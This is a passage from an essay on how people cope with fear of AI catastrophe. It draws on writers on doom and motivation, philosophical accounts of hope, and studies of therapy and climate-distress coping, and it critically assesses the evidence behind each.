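This arithmetic doesn't supply the motivation to work. In his essay series *Replacing Guilt*, Soares argues that many people, especially those who try to do as much good as they can, rely on guilt for that motivation. Some waste a day watching television and use the shame to make themselves work the next day. Others work until they are exhausted because they feel guilty whenever they stop. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive.

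Soares wants people to stop feeling obliged to save the world and ask what they would do if they had no obligations. If they still care about something larger than themselves, they can work for that. In *Replacing Guilt* he advises them to take, at each moment, the available action that seems most likely to lead to a good future. This advice applies whatever the odds, because even someone who expects to lose can tell that one action is better than another. He also tells readers to accept that they may lose, and to treat their failures as information about what to do next.

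People who stop feeling guilty may also stop working. Soares mentions that while he was publishing the series, three people told him he had broken their motivation. One cared less about what he was working on, and another could no longer force himself to work. Soares saw this as partly intended, since he planned to give them a better motive later in the series. Three reports are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that it is easier to remove guilt than to replace it with another motive.

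His rule also gives little guidance on how much to work. Resting on Sunday may be the action most likely to lead to a good future if it helps someone work better during the week. But someone who already feels guilty about resting can ask herself every hour whether she has rested enough, and then feel that she is failing to follow the rule as well.

Some people seem able to work steadily whatever they expect. One member of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, wrote that he had been working about as hard as he could since 2015, for 50 to 70 hours a week. He thought he would work about as hard if he expected powerful AI five years sooner or fifteen years later. He blamed his past periods of depression or burnout on his workplaces and his own mistakes rather than on his forecasts. However, people who burned out for good were not there to give their own accounts.

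### Critics of the focus on doom

Yudkowsky and Soares take the danger as given and ask how to work under it. Valentine, a long-standing member of the same community, suspects that the community's fear is partly about something else. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, he compares its talk of doom to a Shepard tone, a looped sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever. He suggests that some people carry pain from infancy that they can't recognise as their own, so they see it in the world instead and gather with others who confirm that the world is terrifying. He doesn't insist on this explanation, and he accepts that AI is a real problem, but he argues that a person can be right about a danger and still exaggerate it because of some other distress.

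Valentine also thinks that frightening people into action is a bad strategy for a slow danger. Alarm helps people escape a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm only leaves them exhausted as well as trapped. He misses the excitement he found when he joined in 2011, and would like people to spend more time describing a future they want. He proposed that people pause and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt basically as it had in 2025. He wasn't asking anyone to stop at once, and he supported the campaigns then under way and had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

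One reader objected to the date because most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected powerful AI between about 2032 and 2037, so its absence in 2028 would hardly count against them. Another pointed out that slow progress would show that AI was further away, not that it would be safe when it came. A third agreed about burnout but thought Valentine had the timing backwards, since people should relax now and work hardest near the end. Given how far AI advanced in 2026, Valentine's condition already looks unlikely to be met. That doesn't settle the matter either, because real progress and the loop he describes would both make people gloomier.

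Valentine said that the objections about dates missed his point. He wanted to know what people would observe if distress, rather than evidence, was driving the talk of doom. People who follow the evidence can't expect to become steadily more worried. If a forecaster knows that next year's news will raise her p(doom), she should raise it now. Researchers could test for this by asking forum members to write down which events in the coming year would reassure them and which would alarm them, and by how much. If their estimates rose after alarming events but failed to fall after reassuring ones, that would support the idea that distress was driving them. A few years of rising estimates would not be enough, because the news might really have been bad.

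Yann LeCun, who puts p(doom) at effectively zero, wrote while chief AI scientist at Meta that "pessimists just get depressed and give up", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He accepts that fear can help people focus on finding solutions, but thinks predictions of doom have the opposite effect because they make catastrophe seem inevitable. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich, so optimists can make this mistake too.

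LeCun and Chollet were reacting to messages from the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. One member described months of grief, and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. These messages show that some people were suffering, but not that they had given up, since they were taking part in a campaign group. The person who shared the messages had also picked them to make a point. LeCun himself complained that a few well-funded radicals had great influence on regulators, which is not how people act when they have given up. He may have meant that a few leaders are active while their followers despair, but in the experiments described earlier, frightening messages seldom made people do less.

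Predictions of doom could be true even if they made people helpless. That effect would be a reason to deliver them carefully, and perhaps to tell listeners what they can do. Yudkowsky considered whether to pretend things were fine to keep people's spirits up, and rejected the idea. If well-meaning people lie about how much hope there is, nobody will have reason to believe them when they find a plan that might work.

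### What does hope require?

Many philosophers would say that a person with a p(doom) of 99% can still hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), on the standard account, hoping for an outcome means wanting it and believing it possible, however unlikely. Hope therefore differs from optimism, which requires thinking that things will probably go well. On this account, almost everyone who works on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, hopes that humanity will survive.

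Hope seems to require more than wanting an outcome and believing it possible. In 2009 the philosopher Ariel Meirav pointed out that two people can want the same outcome and agree on its probability, yet one hopes and the other despairs. Two safety researchers might both desperately want to live and both put the chance at 1%, but only one might still be making plans. Andrew Chignell thinks they differ because the hopeful researcher focuses on survival being possible and the despairing one on how unlikely it is. Meirav himself thinks people hope when they see whatever the outcome depends on, such as fate or God, as good. His view fits AI badly, because a campaigner may hope that a government will act even though she thinks it is corrupt.

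Philip Pettit distinguishes two kinds of hope by how people act. He accepts that the standard account, in which hope means wanting an outcome and thinking it possible, describes a superficial kind. Someone may hope in this sense that scientists will invent a life-extending drug without making any plans around it. In a more substantial kind of hope, a person acts as if the outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, even if she doesn't believe this. Pettit compares it to precaution, in which people act as if something they fear will happen, as a driver does when she fastens her seat belt without expecting to crash. Substantial hope can make sense for someone who would lose heart if she let every piece of bad news affect her plans.

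Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, argues that hoping for something means treating certain feelings, plans and daydreams about it as justified. Against Pettit, she argues that hopeful people usually look at their actual chances and decide these are good enough to try, rather than acting as if the chances were better. She imagines two patients with terminal cancer, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a new drug. Both know they have less than a 1% chance of benefiting, and both badly want a cure. Alan takes part mainly to help future patients, while the slim chance of a cure keeps Bess going. Only Bess treats the possibility of a cure as a reason to organise her life around it.

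A safety researcher could be like Bess and work because humanity might survive. She could also be like Alan and work for other reasons, perhaps because the research is interesting or because she would be ashamed not to try. Alan would probably cope better than Bess with a bad result, since his reason for taking part doesn't depend on a cure.

Philosophers also disagree about when such hope is reasonable. Martin thinks it is reasonable if it serves the person's other goals. Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, thinks people may hope only if they have adequate reasons, but that reasons never oblige them to. If he is right, a researcher in despair may be unlucky without being irrational. Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, argue that usefulness isn't the only justification for hope, because some hopes are part of who a person is. A woman who has spent her life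 fighting for nuclear disarmament might hardly recognise herself if she stopped hoping for it. Many people have hopes like this, but there is reason to be suspicious of them, since someone who can't imagine giving up a hope may keep it despite any evidence.

### Must hope distort belief?

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that hope corrupts judgement by making what we wish for look probable. If that were always true, a safety researcher would have to choose between hope and accuracy. On the standard account she doesn't, because hope requires her only to believe that survival is possible. She doesn't have to choose on Martin's account either, since it is irrational to give a hoped-for outcome a probability that the evidence doesn't support, according to *How We Hope*, a review of Martin's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bess may build her life around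 a 1% chance as long as she doesn't inflate it to 20%. In the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians mentioned earlier, many people wished strongly for peace without expecting it, which suggests that people can hope for something without overestimating its probability.

Pettit's kind of hope is riskier, and close to what Yudkowsky warned against. Suppose a researcher believes that her method for detecting deception in AI models has a 2% chance of working, but acts as if it had a 50% chance. While she is fixing bugs, this does no harm and may keep her going. But if an AI company asks whether it can rely on her method to release a dangerous model, she must give the 2% figure. She should also use that figure when deciding whether to give up the method for a better one. Acting on a favourable assumption is fairly safe when she has already chosen a task and only needs the energy to do it, but dangerous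 when the assumption affects which task she chooses or what she tells other people.

The two numbers may be hard to keep separate in practice. Someone who talks and plans for years as if she will succeed could easily come to believe it, particularly if her salary depends on it. She could protect herself by writing down her real estimate before each project and asking a colleague with no stake in the project to write one too.

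Despair can distort belief as well. A researcher who is tired of being disappointed may find it a relief to decide that nothing will work, and then stop looking for evidence that something might. The American philosopher William James asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear". In AI safety, either mistake could do great harm. False hope might lead a company to release a model it should have withheld, and someone who wrongly despairs might abandon the research that would have made the model safe.

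### Radical hope

All these accounts assume that people know what they are hoping for. Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about people who could not know. In a review of the book, *A Different Kind of Courage*, Taylor (2007) explains that the Crow, a Native American people, had built their lives around hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending it to the death, which was one way of "counting coups". Near the end of the nineteenth century, the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved to a reservation. Without war, planting a stick meant nothing, so a warrior could no longer count coups or even fail to. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said of this time, "After this nothing happened."

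As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream. The Crow took it as a prediction that their way of life would end, and as advice to be like the chickadee, which listens and learns from others. Plenty Coups concluded that they would find some new way to live well, though he could not say what it would be. Lear calls this radical hope because it is hope for a good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand.

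Taylor asks how this hope differs from wishful thinking. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it was dishonourable to cooperate with the American government, which had repeatedly broken its agreements. Lear declines to say whether Sitting Bull or Plenty Coups was right. Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly, because he never trusted the government and prepared his people to resist it by other means. He urged young Crow to go to university and led delegations to Washington that succeeded in keeping large areas of Crow land. Taylor is less sure that anyone can sustain such a hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience.

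In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes how the hope turned out in one case. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, struggled for a year to put on an exhibition about her people at the Field Museum in Chicago. At a ceremony celebrating it, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. Plenty Coups could not have imagined that a museum exhibition would ever count. Lear admits that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant. He was working out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true.

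Radical hope could help people who fear that AI will make their lives meaningless. A programmer who takes pride in her skill may be unable to say what she would be proud of in a world where machines write all the software. Lear's book gives her a reason to think there could still be something. But few outcomes would contradict a hope this vague, so she could also use it to excuse almost anything AI companies do. Plenty Coups avoided that by bargaining hard over land and schooling while leaving open what a good life would look like.

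It is much less help to people who fear extinction. The Crow lost their way of life, but many of them survived, and their descendants found a new meaning for counting coups. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to discover a new way to live well. Someone who fears that can only hope, in the ordinary sense, that it doesn't happen.

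## What helps people whose fear may be justified?

Therapists can help people who fear a real danger without telling them they are safe. In a small trial, online therapy eased distress about climate change. Working on the problem calms some people but leaves others more distressed, perhaps because they feel too much depends on them. People who joined a peer-led programme used by some AI safety workers felt better afterwards, but there was no untreated comparison group, so it is unclear how much the programme helped.

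### Therapy that doesn't dispute the danger

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for what they fear. In his interview with Rodriguez, Greenberg gives the example of someone who concludes that a friend no longer likes her because the friend hasn't texted back. She will often feel better once she considers the evidence for and against this. Greenberg thinks the exercise is unhelpful for someone who has already studied the arguments about AI and still finds a catastrophe likely. Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational, and she felt worse.

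Weighing the evidence can still help with a person's other beliefs. For example, a safety researcher may be right about the danger from AI but wrong that her colleagues will despise her for taking a holiday.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, avoids the argument about evidence. It aims to help people do what matters to them even while they are afraid. Therapists usually describe six skills, which patients can learn in any order. Bella might use them like this:

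1. Acceptance: when her chest tightens, she lets the feeling stay instead of opening a news site to get rid of it.
2. Defusion: she tells herself "I'm having the thought that we have one year left", and neither argues with the thought nor obeys it.
3. Attention to the present: she notices the taste of her coffee and what her friend is saying.
4. A wider sense of self: she remembers that she has had many fears and is not the same thing as any of them.
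5. Values: she decides what kind of person she wants to be, such as a loyal friend and an honest scientist.
6. Committed action: she picks a small step that fits those values, such as visiting her sister on Thursday, and takes it even if she is anxious that day.

None of these steps depends on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is. She accepts her fear without accepting the catastrophe. Greenberg uses "acceptance" in a similar way, comparing it to the attitude of a patient with a probably fatal illness who stops raging against the odds and does everything possible to improve them.

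Defusion has a risk, because a frightening thought may be true and urgent. A tester who keeps thinking that a model is unsafe should check whether the thought is right and tell someone, rather than simply watch it go by. ACT can help her stay calm enough to do this, but she still needs evidence about the model.

Another option is exposure therapy, which 80,000 Hours covers in an interview partly for people who feel anxious when they think about the end of the world. Someone with a phobia of spiders spends time near one and learns that it doesn't hurt her. A patient who fears extinction can't learn that it is harmless, but she might learn that she can think about it for 20 minutes and then cook dinner.

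### How much fear is useful?

Rodriguez said that intense fear felt like the correct response to such a large problem. Greenberg asked her to imagine a dial that controls how much fear she feels, and whether she would leave it where it is, turn it to zero, or choose something in between. She said she would turn it way down, but not to zero. Greenberg has found that some patients resist therapy because they think the therapist wants them to feel no fear at all, and the question lets them choose their own level.

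How bad a danger is and how much fear helps someone deal with it are separate questions. Fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, but Greenberg argues that it harms their health and judgement when it lasts for years. People may not know how much fear is best for them. For example, someone who has always been motivated by fear has never seen how much she would do without it.

Constantly checking the news keeps anxiety high. Greenberg points out that most updates only remind readers of a danger they already know about, and that checking can teach them that they are safe only while they keep watching. He suggests choosing a few trusted sources and reading them at set times. A replacement for scrolling should meet the same need. Someone who scrolls to rest could walk her dog instead, but answering work emails wouldn't give her that rest. A researcher whose job requires following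 new models can't avoid alarming news, but she could limit it to working hours.

Greenberg also wants people to rely less on motives such as guilt and self-criticism, for which he borrows the term "dirty fuel", and more on "clean fuel" such as curiosity, rewards and the company of colleagues. He advises trying clean fuel on small, unimportant tasks first. This seems wise, since some of Soares's readers lost their motivation when they gave up guilt.

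To people who feel guilty about resting, Greenberg offers a rough equation:

productivity = time × efficiency × importance

Suppose a researcher works 70 hours a week at 70% efficiency. She gets as much done as she would in 49 hours at full efficiency, so a rested colleague who works 50 hours achieves slightly more. These figures are invented, and some people may work 70 hours without slowing down. A researcher could find out whether she slows down by comparing what she finishes in long and short weeks.

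In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name that approach as most helpful. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway.

### Joanna Macy's despair work

Group work on this kind of fear predates the worry about AI. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and antinuclear activist, began leading workshops on despair in the late 1970s and described them in her 1983 book *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*. In the later version of the workshops, participants start with what they are grateful for and then talk about their grief for the world, often to a partner who listens without replying. They then consider their connections with other people and living things, and finally plan what to do.

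Macy believed that people use up energy shutting out their pain about the world, and that they recover that energy by expressing the pain together. Her theory resembles Lifton's idea of numbing and is hard to test for the same reason. People may also feel better after a workshop because they spent a weekend with sympathetic people. Support groups for people worried about the climate, such as climate cafés, now do something similar. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) write in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* that evidence-based guidance on supporting young people with climate distress remains scarce.

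### Ojala's three ways of coping

Maria Ojala has studied how young people cope with climate change without professional help. Lazarus distinguished problem-focused coping from emotion-focused coping, which in Ojala's studies usually meant playing down the threat. She adds meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their beliefs and values to create good feelings that make the bad ones bearable.

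Ojala (2012), in *How do children cope with global climate change?*, gave questionnaires to 293 Swedish 12-year-olds:

| Way of coping | Example statement | Correlation with environmental behaviour | Correlation with negative feelings | Correlation with life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-focused | "I think about what I myself can do" | 0.70 | 0.19 | No reliable link |
| Emotion-focused | "I think that the problem is exaggerated" | −0.38 | −0.16 | No reliable link |
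| Meaning-focused | "I trust scientists to come up with a solution in the future" | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

Children who looked for solutions did more for the environment but felt slightly worse, while those who played down the threat did less and felt slightly better. Only meaning-focused coping was associated with both doing more and feeling better, although its link with negative feelings was very weak.

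Ojala also found that meaning-focused coping seemed to protect children who looked for solutions from negative feelings. Among children who used little meaning-focused coping, those who were one standard deviation higher in problem-focused coping, or looking for solutions, had negative feelings that were about 0.44 standard deviations stronger. Among children who used a lot of meaning-focused coping, the difference was 0.10 and could have been due to chance.

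Because Ojala questioned the children only once, the results don't show what caused what. Looking for solutions may have made children worry, or worried children may have looked for solutions. Part of the 0.70 correlation between problem-focused coping and environmental behaviour also comes from overlap between the two measures, since both counted talking to other people about what to do.

In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) found the same three ways of coping among 321 older students, with similar links to behaviour. But looking for solutions may not make everyone feel worse. In a Canadian study, *Psychometric properties of an Adapted Climate Change Coping Scale* (2025), every way of coping was associated with better wellbeing.

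Many people in AI safety would find it difficult to use meaning-focused coping as Ojala measured it. Her statements include trusting politicians and having faith that humanity can fix all problems, and a researcher with a p(doom) of 90% can't honestly agree with those. The psychologist Susan Folkman, whose work Ojala draws on, understood this kind of coping more broadly. People who care for a dying partner can't cure the illness, but they can find value in the caring and set themselves new goals. A pessimistic researcher could similarly take satisfaction in a carefully designed safety test. Ojala's results don't show whether this would protect the researcher as well as trust seemed to protect the children.

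Playing down a threat isn't always a mistake. Ojala notes that even denial can help for a short time, for instance after a sudden death. A teacher who can do almost nothing about AI may lose little by putting it out of her mind, but a regulator who did the same could miss a dangerous model.

### Does acting relieve anxiety?

Some of Greenberg's respondents became less anxious once they started working on the problem. Mental health specialists routinely recommend action for climate anxiety too, according to *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024). McLean tested this by surveying 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand monthly for five months. She compared each person with their own usual level, so lasting differences between anxious and calm people couldn't explain the results. When people did more for the environment than usual, they were not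 reliably less anxious a month later. But most participants had very little climate anxiety to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

Salla Veijonaho followed adolescents in Finland for up to three years. According to the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, those who did more than usual for the environment later became more distressed about climate change. She suggests that doing more showed them how large the problem was, or that they took too much personal responsibility for something no individual can solve. Adolescents who were hopeful and trusted society did not become more distressed when they did more.

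Hope may also help. In a survey of more than 5,000 Finnish adults, those who combined hope with action had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Climate-related depressive symptoms may be alleviated through action and hope*. But good mental health may have made them hopeful, rather than the reverse.

These studies mostly concerned what people do in daily life. Thompson and colleagues studied collective action by comparing 151 young British activists and environmental volunteers with 90 other young people over a year. After six months, the activists and volunteers were more distressed about climate change than others who had started at the same level of distress, but they also had better wellbeing, more hope and closer ties to other people. After a year, they were less distressed and impaired by climate change, and their wellbeing was still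 better. One participant said that dread and anger had partly given way to "community levity".

This suggests that newcomers to activism may feel worse about the threat before they feel better, but the study can't show this because participants in the first group were already activists or volunteers when it began. For the same reason, it is puzzling that within six months their wellbeing was 5.6 points higher than that of comparable non-activists, on a scale that runs only from 7 to 35. The study hadn't changed what they were doing. Participants had chosen their own groups, and only 127 of the 241 answered the final survey, so other differences between the groups, or between those who stayed and those who left, may have produced part of the effect.

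Thompson and colleagues' analysis linked closer ties to better wellbeing but also to more climate distress at the end of the year. Friends in a movement may make life happier while also making the danger harder to forget. In *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, people who took individual action had less psychological distress, while those who took collective action had more. One possible reason is that someone insulating her house can finish the job, while a campaigner may lose vote after vote.

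For AI, the evidence on action is mostly anecdotal. Scientific American's *'AI Anxiety' Is on the Rise* describes Kat Lyons, an animation background artist who feared losing work to AI and felt more secure and hopeful after getting involved in a union. A union can bargain over jobs but can't give people the same protection against extinction. If the climate results carry over, action is most likely to add strain for someone like Dmitry, who works all the time and has made AI safety his whole life. It may be easier to bear for someone who shares the work and believes others are doing their part too.

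### A trial of therapy for climate distress

Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 people to either eight weeks of online CBT with a therapist's support or a waiting list. The treated group ended up less distressed about climate change (d = 0.79), so a random treated person had about a 71% chance of being less distressed than a random person on the waiting list. Depression, stress and quality of life improved by similar amounts, but anxiety did not differ reliably between the groups.

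*Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* is based on interviews with people who had received the treatment. It describes anxiety as a rational response to a severe threat, and the therapists did not need to treat the fear as a mistake.

The trial had only 30 people in each group, so the true effect on climate distress could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3. Waiting lists can also make a treatment look better than it is, because people who are waiting may put off trying anything else. Lindhe and colleagues concluded that the therapy reduced distress without reducing pro-environmental behaviour, which would reassure safety researchers who worry that feeling calmer will make them work less. But the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in behaviour only if the drop was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so it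 could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Peer groups and the extra hours

Rethink Wellbeing (2026) runs the CBT Lab, a free online programme for people who want to do a lot of good. Small groups, each led by a trained volunteer, meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and once more in week 12. Between meetings, participants practise techniques from CBT, ACT and mindfulness. Most of the evidence comes from people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Some work on AI safety, and others on problems such as poverty or animal welfare.

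The organisation has told people in AI safety that the programme may add 4 to 8 productive hours to their week. It bases this claim on participants' own reports before and after the programme. According to Rethink Wellbeing, 42 participants in the first year gained about 9 hours a week by this measure. Roughly half of the gain was extra time spent working, and the rest came from people rating themselves as more productive while working.

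*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 participants from 2023 to 2025, again without a control group. Over 12 weeks, productivity improved by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the year. Depression scores started at an average of about 9 on a 24-point scale, just below the usual cutoff for moderate depression, and fell by about 2 to 2.6 points.

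Similar results in three years make a fluke unlikely, but they don't show that the programme caused the improvement. People probably sign up when they are struggling more than usual, and many would feel better three months later anyway. If they would have improved by 0.3 standard deviations without help, the programme would account for only 0.2 of a measured gain of 0.5. Participants who have given up five hours a week may also want to believe the programme was worthwhile, and some of the evaluators helped to run it.

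Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024, but in the study it ran that year, participants chose between the standard programme, a version with less guidance and one based on a different kind of therapy. Results did not differ reliably between the three. However, people attended 81% of sessions in the standard programme and only 51% in the version with less guidance, so regular contact with a group may help people keep attending. The organisation says that the study had no untreated control group and that its figures are not causal estimates.

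One reader asked whether promising productivity was wise when so many people in the community already feel pressure to be productive. The programme manager replied that some of them don't think they deserve help for their own sake, and that the promise gets them to apply. Once they join, they can work on changing the belief that their worth depends on being productive. The promise may well attract the people who most need the programme, but it makes the extra hours an odd measure of success. If a researcher who works 70 hours a week learns to stop at 50, she has probably benefited, but this measure would record a loss of 20 hours.
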